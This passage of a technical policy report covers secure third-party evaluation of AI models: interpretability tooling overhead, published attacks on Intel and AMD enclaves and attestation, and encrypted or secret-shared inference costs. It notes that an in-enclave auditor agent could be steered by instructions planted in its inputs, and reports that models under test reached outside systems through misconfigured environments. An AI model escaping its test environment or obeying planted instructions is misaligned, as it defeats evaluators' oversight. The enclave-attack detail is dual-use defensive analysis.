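Most of the extra time comes from having to turn off CUDA Graphs, which vLLM normally uses to record the hundreds of instructions behind each token once and then replay them with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens copies out activations with small pieces of Python code that run as each layer finishes, and a replay would skip that code because it runs entirely on the GPU. Without CUDA Graphs, every instruction incurs a delay like the one Asad and Grunseid measured in confidential mode.

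The middle row of the table supports this explanation. vLLM without recordings or vLLM-Lens already loses 33.1%. Adding vLLM-Lens made the confidential run only 2.6% slower, so copying the activations across the encrypted link added little time in this test. It could add more for an evaluator who captures many layers at once.

These percentages leave out a larger slowdown from turning off the recordings, which made vLLM 3.6 times as slow even without confidential mode. An evaluator who studies activations inside an enclave therefore waits more than four times as long as one who only reads text there (2.168 seconds against 0.494). Large batches probably reduce this slowdown, because each instruction then gives the GPU more work. The vLLM-Lens post reports a slowdown of only about 20% compared with ordinary vLLM for 1,000 prompts on one GPU.

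OpenMined's announcement of November 2026 mentions only "5–7% extra inference time" on a 744-billion-parameter model, which matches the 6.7% for ordinary text generation. Reading GLM-5.1's internals with the current tool adds 33%.

Better software could recover some of the lost speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off recording only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet done for vLLM-Lens. NVIDIA describes a similar improvement in SGLang, another serving program, which now records parts of the work that it used to send one instruction at a time. But speed is hardly the main obstacle, since taking 38% longer would have meant about eight minutes instead of six for the GLM-5 probes.

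Whether the design is secure remains largely an open question after the test. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test had no secret model to protect and no developer deciding what to release. The published results cover speed and include no attempt to steal weights through the egress pipeline. vLLM-Lens also covers only part of the planned interface. As released, it reads and changes the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer updates and passes on. Expert-routing analysis and input gradients would need more code.

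### Research that fits badly

Exploratory research often starts without a clear question. A researcher looks at some activations, notices a pattern and tries something else. This work becomes slow if each look requires a written experiment and a decision about what to export. A researcher who sees only summary numbers may also never notice the pattern.

*Auditor in a box* discusses replacing the human intermediary with a trusted language model that works inside the enclave. This agent could explore freely and send out a short report, without anyone having to specify every computation in advance. The automated investigator in AuditBench worked roughly this way, with mixed success. Each side would have to trust that the other couldn't manipulate the agent, for example by planting instructions in the material it reads. The limit on egress would still have to apply, because a written report can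 contain hidden data.

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of memory. Training all of its weights with a standard method takes about 16 bytes per weight, to store the weights, their gradients and the training program's running averages. GLM-5.1 would need about 12 terabytes, more than ten times what eight H200s hold, and confidential computing across many machines is still slow. Evaluators can save most of this memory by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Alan Cooney's *vLLM-lens* can run a model with such an adapter, according to its documentation, but evaluators would need different software to train the adapter inside the enclave.

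Pour Demain's four-operation interface does not include fine-tuning. This is a serious gap because, as the first section explained, the case for fine-tuning access is stronger than the case for reading activations. Steering may partly make up for this, because some of Che and colleagues' tampering attacks changed activations instead of weights. Charnock and colleagues add that fine-tuning access is especially useful when customers can modify the model, because it lets the evaluator test what customers could turn it into.

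A researcher who wants vLLM-Lens to read something new has to edit its source code. The announcement says AI coding agents can do this fairly easily, but inside an enclave each edit changes the software's measurement, so both sides must approve it again. NNsight avoids many of these edits because its graphs can combine 217 basic operations and can include gradients and training loops. But graphs are harder to debug, as vLLM-Lens's developers found when they tried it. The vLLM-Lens developers are working on a more open interface in the style of Garçon, which would be easier to use but would leave the model's developer relying almost entirely on the egress pipeline.

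### Who writes the menu

Whoever writes a fixed list of operations decides what evaluators can find. Suppose the interface for the small network returned h₁ and the score but not h₂. An evaluator could work out that something other than h₁ was causing the refusal, but not what it was. With a real model, a developer could offer activations from only a few layers, or leave out the operation most likely to reveal something embarrassing. Such gaps can also arise without bad faith. vLLM-Lens leaves out much of the model because its developers started with the residual stream.

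Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test, not just a fairness score* likewise argues that companies shouldn't define the benchmark and select the evidence for AI audits generally without outside scrutiny. Shevlane had already noted that developers could hand decisions about access to others, or that governments could regulate them. If an outside body set one standard interface for all developers, a company that withheld an operation would at least have to do so openly.

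The objection is strongest when evaluators can only choose from a short list of finished analyses, such as "run our deception test". It is much weaker if they can capture activations at any layer and use their own transcripts, because the developer can't easily predict what they will look for. A language of basic operations, like NNsight's, weakens it further. Even then, the developer can limit what evaluators find by refusing to export results, and it can always cite the risk of theft. Evaluators can publish which operations and layers they could use and which requests the developer refused, so that readers can tell whether "no sign of deception" came from a search of the whole model or of a single layer.

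## How enclaves have been broken, and whom the parties must still trust

Double-blind tests and restricted interfaces depend on secure enclaves, and researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves that Intel and AMD sell. Most of these attacks would be hard for an outsider but much easier for the machine's owner, who in an evaluation may be one of the two sides.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, distinguishes four kinds of attacker: a tenant who rents space on the same server, an administrator who controls the server's software, a physical attacker who can open the machine, and the chip's manufacturer or someone in its supply chain who can copy the secret keys. Chip makers design enclaves to stop tenants and administrators but not physical attackers, and they assume that nobody has corrupted the manufacturer.

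### Attacks from outside the server

An attacker who controls nothing on the server has few options. ANSSI expects ordinary virtual machines to keep tenants apart, and an evaluator who rents a whole eight-GPU machine doesn't share it with other tenants.

The connection to the server is a weaker point, because attestation identifies the software on a machine but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, showing that an attacker could divert a connection so that the user's software checked a genuine enclave but encrypted its data for a different, compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp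 and the product Contrast. In an evaluation, the same attack could send the secret questions, or the key to the weights, to the wrong machine.

### Attacks by the server's operator

An enclave hides the contents of memory, but the host still manages that memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and can see which ones the enclave uses. Suppose a language model looks up each token in a table where every row holds 8,192 two-byte numbers. Each row then fills four pages, so the host can tell which token the model looked up from the pages it opens, without decrypting anything. On a GPU machine, this table usually sits in the GPU's own memory, where the host cannot see page use this way. But the program that splits the questions into tokens still runs on the processor, and it uses lookup tables too.

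Timing can reveal similar information. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which the enclave may share with the host's programs. If the host's data takes longer to load than before, the enclave has probably pushed it out of the cache, which hints at which part of memory the enclave was using.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, built a tool that traces memory-access patterns in Intel's TDX enclaves. Intel's response, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), says that software inside the enclave can prevent these leaks if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's response, under the same title, says the techniques are already known and outside the threat model for its own enclaves. It recommends constant-time programs, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret data. Hiding memory patterns as well can take a lot of computation. The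 simplest way to hide a lookup is to read the whole table every time, which for 100,000 rows means reading 1.6 GB per token. Cleverer methods take less, but developers have to apply them throughout the large libraries that AI software uses.

Weights can leak through side channels too. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

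Other attacks exploit mistakes in the chips or their firmware and give the host far more than hints. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that lets a host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. It affects AMD processors from Zen 1 through Zen 5, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, by Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), describes a review that Google carried out with Intel. One flaw in the feature that moves a running virtual machine between servers exposed the machine's entire decrypted state to the host. The host could trigger it after attestation, when the secrets had already arrived, according to SecurityWeek.

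The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two more attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP, from November 2026. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, although the researchers had altered it to pause at the right moment. In an evaluation, such a key might protect the stored weights.

Mior interferes with the start-up process so that some memory protections stay off. The host could then read and change a protected machine's memory, which worked in all 1,000 attempts. The host could also make a malicious machine's attestation report describe a harmless one. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the computer), plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. *Fabricked*, a 2026 paper on an earlier attack, points out that Intel and AMD tell customers they need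 not trust the BIOS. Mior therefore broke a protection that AMD had promised.

AMD can repair flaws like these. For Skyfall it lists new microcode, the chip's lowest-level software, and for Mior new firmware, both dated 12 August 2026. But it planned to send server makers the wider platform updates only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, and each server's owner then has to install them. An evaluator should therefore refuse any machine whose attestation report shows old firmware. This check can fail if the signing keys leak. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a 2026 software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root seed used to derive the key that signs attestation reports. With that seed, an attacker could forge a report that lists an unpatched machine as up to date.

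### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travels between the processor and the memory modules along a set of wires called the memory bus. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the rest of the machine. The interposer can record the encrypted traffic or interfere with it.

Recording works because of how current server chips encrypt memory. The encrypted block c depends only on the key k, the address a and the content m:

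c = E(k, a, m)

The same content at the same address therefore always encrypts to the same value. Suppose a scoring program stores each result in one place, as 1 if the model answered a dangerous question and 0 if it refused. Someone watching the bus sees one of two encrypted values each time. If they know the result for one question, they can work out the results for all the others. Attackers can also build a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to recover a cryptographic key.

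Interference instead exploits the processor's inability to check whether the data it decrypts is current. If the scoring program replaces a 0 with a 1 and the interposer blocks the change, the processor later reads the old 0 without detecting an error.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had safeguards that prevented both problems, but they could protect only 512 MB of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel dropped those safeguards to protect up to a terabyte.

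The table compares the four attacks. The figures for WireTap come from Keysight (2025), a test-equipment maker, and those for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, the researchers' university. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) includes a full parts list for its attack.

| Attack | Memory type | Enclaves affected | Equipment | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Falsified on AMD; Intel's SGX keys exposed to attack |
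| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | SGX keys exposed to attack |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel key recovered |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | TDX reports forged without taking the key |

Current servers use DDR5 memory, so the last two attacks matter most. Chuang and colleagues took the Intel key from a machine that still had the status "UpToDate", and could then sign false reports for any computer. On AMD, they recovered a signing key belonging to a program inside the enclave. Unmitigated Risk also lists AMD's attestation keys among the losses, but the researchers' own summary doesn't.

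The attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection without breaking an NVIDIA chip. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, then ran a chatbot interface with no enclave protection. A GPU enclave relies on the processor's enclave to show that the two chips belong together. A failure in the processor can therefore defeat both chips' protections, even when the chips come from different makers.

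A false report is also the easiest way to steal a large model. If the developer's key service accepts the report, it will send the decryption key to an ordinary computer, where the thief can copy all the weights. Reading the weights off the memory bus is harder, because the TEE.fail equipment monitors only one memory channel, on servers that need at least 16, and most of the weights are in the GPU's memory.

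Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the protection it offers and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. It kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025) for its newer processors, the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and the Xeon 6. AMD also plans no fix for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it could not change the encryption in existing chips through an update.

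Intel recommended an optional mode that adds integrity checks, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM. In the DDRop research a year later, this mode stopped the researchers from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but they could still forge the report of a machine they ran themselves. Such a forged report could trick a key service.

All four attacks require physical access to the server, which is much harder for a foreign hacker to get than for the server's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the operating system. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could get physical access, including technicians, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and governments that can demand it.

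### How the risk depends on the host

The same interposer threatens different secrets depending on where the machine stands.

| Host | Who could attack the machine | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer or its staff | The secret test and the proof of which model ran |
| The evaluator | The evaluator, its staff or an intruder on its premises | The weights |
| A neutral organisation | The host, its staff or a visitor from either side | The weights, the test and the proof |
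| A cloud company that also developed the model | The company or its staff | The secret test and the proof of which model ran |
| Any of these | A chip maker, or whoever obtains its signing keys | The weights, the test and the proof |

A developer that hosts the machine could use a forged attestation report to persuade the evaluator to send its questions to a computer where the developer can read them. The developer could also answer the questions with a safer model than the one it sells. In both cases, the report would look normal to the evaluator.

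If the evaluator hosts the machine, the test is safe from the developer, but the developer has to trust the evaluator's physical security as well as its intentions. Evaluators are often much smaller than the companies they test, and a spy may find it easier to bribe one of their technicians. The developer also can't undo a theft of its weights, while the writers of an exposed question set can replace it with some work.

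A neutral host has less reason to cheat for either side, but both secrets then depend on a third party's staff.

The parties can reduce these risks by agreeing on a particular machine and inspecting it together. They could record the identity of its processor and accept reports only from that chip, so a key stolen from another computer would be useless. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are building lists of accepted processors, along with checks that a machine is in a trusted data centre. Intel suggests that owners use their certificates to show which machines are theirs. Even with these measures, the host could open the machine after the inspection, so the parties would still need locks or guards.

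The host also has to guard against the model itself, since in 2026 several models under test reached real outside systems through misconfigured test environments.

### One layer among several

ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It advises customers who distrust their cloud company to choose another one, or to use their own hardware in a building they control. This advice is hard to follow in an evaluation, because each side worries about using a building the other controls.

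ANSSI also found that customers could not check everything that runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the cloud services of the time. The cloud company usually supplies the first code to run, and customers often can't review or replace it. No enclave system of this kind had passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. ANSSI still recommends turning the protection on where it is available, as one layer of defence. The protection makes it harder to read memory directly, for example, and helps contain a flaw that lets one tenant spy on another.

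Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is more hopeful about the long run. She wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. She asks whether enclaves could help countries verify an AI treaty when the inspected country has the chips in its own buildings and may have influence over their makers. She judges today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for this purpose, but calls their security problems "numerous and fixable". Companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to fix many of these problems.

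Her optimism fits the software flaws, which makers can patch. It applies less to attacks on the memory bus, because preventing them will probably require new chips and evaluators have to work with the chips that exist now. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

How much these flaws matter depends on what the enclave is for. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, a 2026 paper, argues that the known flaws shouldn't prevent the use of enclaves to check research results. Similar reasoning supports using them to protect ordinary test questions. In the Gemini tests, for example, the main worry was accidental leaks, whereas an attack with an interposer has to be deliberate.

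The argument is much weaker for a leading model's weights when they are held on someone else's premises. The likely thieves include state intelligence services, which can buy a $159 circuit board and may be able to place someone in the building. An enclave adds useful protection for these weights but can't adequately replace physical security.

### When the provider is also the developer

Even if an enclave is perfectly built, the parties must still trust the chip maker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key could produce valid reports for any software without owning the chip. She considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept, and thinks countries in a treaty would probably refuse to rely only on chip makers from one country. An evaluator testing a commercial model faces a smaller risk, because Intel or AMD would endanger a large business by helping a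 customer cheat. The risk grows if a government can force the maker to cooperate. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan would let outsiders check more of the hardware, but not how the factory handles the keys.

Cloud companies often play several of the other trusted roles. They may own the machine, supply the first code that runs on it, store the decryption keys and check the attestation reports. ANSSI warns that most of the benefit of an enclave disappears when a customer's data passes through the provider's own services. It advises customers who don't trust the provider to get their keys from someone else.

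Google held most of these positions in the Gemini tests, and it was also the developer being tested. It therefore had more to gain from a flattering result than a cloud provider with no model of its own would have had.

Google also knows a lot about how enclaves fail. Its staff helped find the flaws in Intel's TDX and took part in the Skyfall research. One of DDRop's nine authors worked at Google, and DDRop was still secret when Google announced the Gemini tests on 27 August 2026. This research makes enclaves safer for everyone, and nothing suggests that Google misused it. But while AVERI, the first outside evaluator, was relying on an Intel processor in Google's building, someone at Google probably already knew of an unpublished way to attack such machines.

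In the Gemini tests, the chips came from other companies. But Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Gloria Z notes that Google's private AI service already uses enclaves on them. If Google ran a future evaluation on TPUs, the company under test would also have made the chip used to verify the result.

An evaluator can ask Google to let an independent service check the attestation and hold the keys. Running the whole test in another company's cloud would separate the roles more completely, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with Gemini's weights.

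## Computing on encrypted or divided data

An enclave protects the weights and the test only if its chip works as the maker promised. Two cryptographic methods remove this dependence, because the computer doing the calculation never holds the protected data in readable form. Secure multi-party computation splits the data between several parties, who compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Either method could in principle run any AI model, but both are far slower than an enclave.

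### Splitting a number in two

Secure multi-party computation often starts with secret sharing. Suppose the developer's secret is a weight, w = 3, and the evaluator's is an input, x = 4. They use two servers, and all sums wrap around at 100, so 103 counts as 3. The developer sends a random number, 58, to the first server and 45 to the second, because 58 + 45 = 103. These numbers are called shares. Each is random on its own, so neither server can learn anything about the weight from its share alone. The evaluator splits 4 into 91 and 13 in the same way.

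Adding the secrets is easy and requires no messages between the servers. The first server adds its two shares and gets 49, and the second does the same and gets 58. The total is 107, which counts as 7.

Multiplying is harder, because the answer depends on products of one server's shares with the other's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. Someone prepares the triple in advance and splits it between the servers. In this example, a is 20, b is 7 and c is 140, which counts as 40.

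| | First server | Second server | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 58 | 45 | 3 |
| x | 91 | 13 | 4 |
| a | 64 | 56 | 20 |
| b | 30 | 77 | 7 |
| c | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| d = w − a | 94 | 89 | 83 |
| e = x − b | 61 | 36 | 97 |
| wx | 64 | 48 | 12 |

The servers show each other their shares of d and e, so both learn that d is 83 and e is 97. This reveals nothing about w and x, because a and b are random and still secret. The product follows from

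wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de

The first server computes 15 + 83 × 30 + 97 × 64 + 83 × 97 = 16,764, which counts as 64. The second server leaves out 83 × 97, which needs to be added only once, and computes 25 + 83 × 77 + 97 × 56 = 11,848, which counts as 48. The two results add up to 112, which counts as 12, the product of 3 and 4.

Each random number must be used only once. If the servers hid two weights with the same a, the difference between the published values would equal the difference between the weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) assumes that a dealer prepares all this material beforehand. A dealer who secretly helped one server could expose the other side's data, so both sides would have to trust the dealer or use more cryptography to generate the triples together.

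### Calculating on encrypted numbers

A toy scheme, much too weak for real use, shows how homomorphic encryption works. The evaluator's secret key is the number 10,007. To encrypt a digit, the evaluator adds a small random multiple of 10, called noise, and a random multiple of the key:

3 → 3 + 20 + 5 × 10,007 = 50,058

2 → 2 + 30 + 8 × 10,007 = 80,088

To decrypt, the evaluator divides by the key and reads the last digit of the remainder. For 50,058 the remainder is 23, so the digit is 3.

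The developer can add and multiply these encrypted numbers without the key. Their sum is 130,146, which leaves a remainder of 55 and decrypts to 5. Their product is 4,009,045,104, which leaves a remainder of 736 and decrypts to 6. Both answers are right, but multiplying the numbers also multiplied their remainders, 23 and 32, to give 736. Multiplying by the encrypted 3 again gives 23 × 736 = 16,928, which is larger than the key, so the evaluator's division leaves 6,921 instead. That decrypts to 1, but the correct answer is 8, the last digit of 3 × 2 × 3.

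Most recent systems for language models use CKKS, a scheme that packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block, or ciphertext, and gives approximate answers. CKKS rescales the ciphertext after each multiplication to limit the growth of noise, and each rescaling uses up one of a limited number of levels. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), the ciphertext has 13 levels available before it needs refreshing.

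The refreshing step is called bootstrapping. The server essentially runs decryption while everything stays encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same numbers with its levels restored. On an H100 GPU, one bootstrap took Kanpak and Unat 0.37 seconds, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 14.5 milliseconds on a newer B200 with different settings. Its version of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, needs 5,890 bootstraps to read a 128-token prompt.

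### One transformer layer, step by step

A transformer layer first normalises its inputs to keep the numbers in a similar range. It then multiplies them by weight matrices and computes scores for how relevant each earlier token is. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, which the layer uses to mix information from the tokens. After another normalisation, the result passes through larger matrices with an activation function, such as max(0, x), in between.

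With secret sharing, matrix products require relatively little communication. If the weights are public, each server multiplies its share of the activations by them and sends nothing. If the weights are secret too, the servers can use a triple made of whole matrices. Multiplying the activations for 128 tokens by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 2.1 billion multiplications, but the servers exchange only about 17 million hidden numbers each way.

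The other functions need comparisons. In the example above, the servers hold 64 and 48, and applying max(0, …) requires determining whether the total is negative, which neither server can do from its own share. Ma and colleagues use function secret sharing, in which the servers publish the total plus a random number and then use prepared keys to calculate shares of the comparison's result. Softmax takes many such steps. For 128 scores, it requires 127 comparisons in seven rounds to find the largest, followed by exponentials and a division.

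Even rounding is difficult. If the servers store 1.5 as 150, every product has two extra digits, and removing them correctly depends on a carry between the two shares. Ma and colleagues found that the non-linear functions and this rounding account for most of the remaining overhead once GPUs handle the matrix products. Distance between the servers adds delay because many steps have to wait for a message. A thousand rounds of messages take 0.1 seconds if each takes 0.1 milliseconds inside a data centre, but 50 seconds if each takes 50 milliseconds between distant cities.

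Homomorphic encryption has no comparisons at all. CKKS can add, multiply and move numbers around within a ciphertext, so developers replace every other function with a polynomial. For x between −1 and 1, for example,

max(0, x) ≈ x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16

is never wrong by more than 1/16. At x = 10, though, it gives 55 instead of 10. A wider range needs a polynomial with higher powers, which uses more levels and therefore more bootstraps. A few unusually large activations can make the whole calculation slower, so Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, put extra tokens before the prompt and mathematically rotate the model's internal numbers to spread out the extremes.

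Softmax needs an extra step because a simple polynomial is accurate only when the scores are small. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the scores first, then undoes the shrinking by repeatedly squaring the resulting proportions and rescaling them to add up to one. For example, shrinking the scores 0 and −4 to 0 and −1 gives proportions of 0.731 and 0.269. One round of squaring and rescaling gives 0.881 and 0.119, and a second gives 0.982 and 0.018, the correct result for the original scores. Most layers of Llama-3-8B need two rounds, but the last needs five.

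The measured running time of a layer depends on how much text it processes. In *Cachemir*, by Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), one new token takes 3.02 seconds to pass through a layer of Llama-3-8B on an A100 GPU. Bootstraps take 1.78 seconds and matrix products 0.82, while softmax, the activation function and the normalisations take only 0.05. These functions add to the running time mainly by using up levels. For a 128-token prompt on an H100, however, Fan and colleagues found that matrix products took 5.65 of 11.12 seconds and bootstraps only 2.30. The common view that non-linear functions take most of the running time therefore holds for secret sharing, but only partly for homomorphic encryption.

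The polynomials also create a problem for safety testing. Fan and colleagues chose the polynomials' ranges by running the model on ordinary text and adding a 20% margin. An evaluator looking for jailbreaks sends strange text, which may push activations outside those ranges. The encrypted model could then fail where the real one doesn't, or not reproduce a failure that the real one has. Jayashankar and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial inputs to future work. Even on normal prompts, the encrypted model can choose a different token from the real one when two are almost equally likely. This happened at one of the 13 prompt lengths that Kanpak and Unat tried on a tiny model.

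### Who holds which secret

An evaluation can use these methods in three ways.

| Arrangement | Who calculates | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator encrypts the prompts | The developer, using readable weights | The length of the prompts and answers | The answers |
| The developer encrypts the weights | The evaluator or a host | The results, because it has the key | The model's structure and any results the developer passes on |
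| Both sides split their data | Two or more servers | Sizes, and any results it is due to receive | Sizes, and any results it is due to receive |

All the homomorphic systems mentioned so far use the first arrangement, which keeps the questions secret even from a developer that controls the whole building. It protects the weights no more than an ordinary API does, since they stay on the developer's servers in both cases. Because the developer can't read the answers, it can't check them for dangerous content or signs of attempted theft. The developer still decides which calculation to run, so it can limit the evaluator to the model's text output.

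In most systems that generate text under encryption, the server sends back encrypted scores for the whole vocabulary, and the user (here, the evaluator) decrypts them, picks a token and sends it back encrypted. These scores can reveal the model's last layer, as an earlier section explained. Kanpak and Unat let the server pick the token under encryption, so the user receives only the chosen tokens. Leaving that choice to the user would have saved only 2.2% of the server's time per token.

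A design that needs less computation would put the developer's weights at risk. *Inference*, documentation from the encryption software company Zama, describes a system in which the server handles only the linear layers, such as the matrix products, and the user's computer does the rest. The two exchange about 2 to 18 MB per token, depending on the model. This protects the user's prompts, but an evaluator using the system would see the unencrypted input and output of every linear layer on the server, which is what an outsider needs to solve for the weights.

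The second arrangement protects weights on somebody else's machine, but it takes more computation. When both the weights and the activations are encrypted, every matrix product multiplies two ciphertexts, which Park and colleagues describe as taking much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by readable numbers. Storage is also a problem. When Jayashankar and colleagues converted the Llama-3-8B weights for use with CKKS, the weights grew to 112 TB, before any encryption. They compressed these to 982 GB by exploiting repeated patterns, which encryption would hide. None of the papers discussed here reports timings for encrypted weights. The developer also has to decrypt the results, so it sees them first and could misreport them.

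*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes the third arrangement, in which the parties split both the inputs and the weights. In an evaluation, the developer can run one server and the evaluator the other. Neither wants to help the other obtain its secret, so the usual objection, that the servers' owners could combine their shares and read everything, is less of a concern. A thief would have to break into both servers. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, so their timings don't cover all the computation this arrangement requires.

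In all three cases, the cryptography hides the inputs but not what the result implies about them, so the limits on results described in the second section still apply. CKKS adds another risk because its decrypted numbers contain traces of the noise. If the evaluator shares raw decrypted scores with the developer, for instance to discuss a surprising answer, the developer may be able to work out the evaluator's key. Kanpak and Unat's security argument relies on the user never sending such results back.

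### Honest-but-curious and cheating parties

Most of this research assumes that the parties are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the procedure but study everything they receive. A cheating party can also change the calculation. If the second server in the multiplication example reported 58 instead of 48, the answer would become 22 instead of 12, and the first server would not detect the error.

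A standard defence is to give every secret a check value. Alongside shares of a secret w, the servers hold shares of kw, where k is a random number that neither of them knows. A server that changes its share of w would have to change its share of kw to match, which it can't do reliably without k. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 system called SHARK that protects against cheating servers, and *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) cites several others. The developer could still split the weights of a safer model at the start, and the servers would run that model faithfully.

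Homomorphic encryption doesn't stop the developer from running a different model or skipping part of the calculation. Jayashankar and colleagues state that the encryption doesn't guarantee a correct result, and they leave cheating servers out of scope. An evaluator using it knows that the questions are secret, but has no better evidence than a customer of the public API about which model answered them.

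### What a test would cost

The TurboFHE system takes 21.6 seconds per prompt with Llama-3-8B, one of the fastest published results for that model (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *TurboFHE*). The paper cites 20 seconds for Sylph, an earlier system with software specialised for several GPUs. The table compares TurboFHE with other recent systems. None of the systems protects against cheating parties. BERT-large is an older model with about 340 million weights that analyses text instead of writing it, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million.

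| Source | Method | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s per 128-token prompt |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200s | 43 s per 128-token prompt |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 366 s per 128-token prompt |
| Park and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-2-7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s per prompt, then 33 s per token written |
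| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | 97 s per token written |
| Kanpak and Unat | Homomorphic | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 4,630 s per 32-token prompt, then 544 s per token written |
| Ma and colleagues | Secret sharing | BERT-large | Two GPU servers | 3.0 s per 128-token input |

Park and colleagues used prompts of 4,096 tokens but encrypted only the last 128. Yu and colleagues added up the times of separate parts instead of timing a whole run.

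The two methods use the network differently. A homomorphic system that generates the whole answer on the server needs a connection only at the start and the end. The evaluator first sends a set of special keys, typically 10 to 50 GB according to Jayashankar and colleagues, and can reuse them for later prompts. Ma and colleagues' servers exchange 2.4 GB for every input and use up 37 GB of prepared keys.

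Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each, and the model answers each with one token. At the speed that You and colleagues report, Llama-3-8B would need about six hours on eight GPUs to take the test under encryption, compared with about 20 seconds on a single B200 without it. With secret sharing, the much smaller BERT-large would process 1,000 inputs in 50 minutes, but the servers would exchange 2.4 terabytes of data and use 37 terabytes of keys.

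Written answers take much longer. With Park and colleagues' system, a 100-token answer would take about 56 minutes, and 1,000 such answers would take about 39 days, or 7,500 GPU-hours. The evaluator could divide the questions among ten such machines and finish in four days, using the same total GPU-hours. A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would need almost four days for a single question.

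These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Kanpak and Unat project that Llama-3-70B would need 15,668 bootstraps for each token it generates. Bootstrapping alone would take 1.6 hours per token on their H100, so a test with a thousand answers of 100 tokens each would take 18 years on one GPU. If each bootstrap took 14.5 milliseconds, as in Jayashankar and colleagues' work, a token would take just under four minutes and the test about nine months.

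Multiplying the time from You and colleagues by 125 gives a very rough estimate for a model with a trillion weights. Each prompt would take 45 minutes and the multiple-choice test about a month, if the hardware had enough memory. The estimate may be too low for a "mixture of experts" model, because the server must not learn which sub-networks a token needs, and the simplest way to ensure that is to run them all.

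### Faster methods and larger models

Encrypted computation has become much faster. PUMA, a secret-sharing system from 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). Among other early systems, Iron exchanged about 285 GB of data and BOLT about 60 GB. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) still used GPT-2. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that NEXUS, an earlier homomorphic system, would have needed 3.7 hours on four A100s to process a 128-token prompt to Llama-3-8B. Their own system took 111 seconds on eight A100s, and a later one by You and colleagues took 41 seconds.

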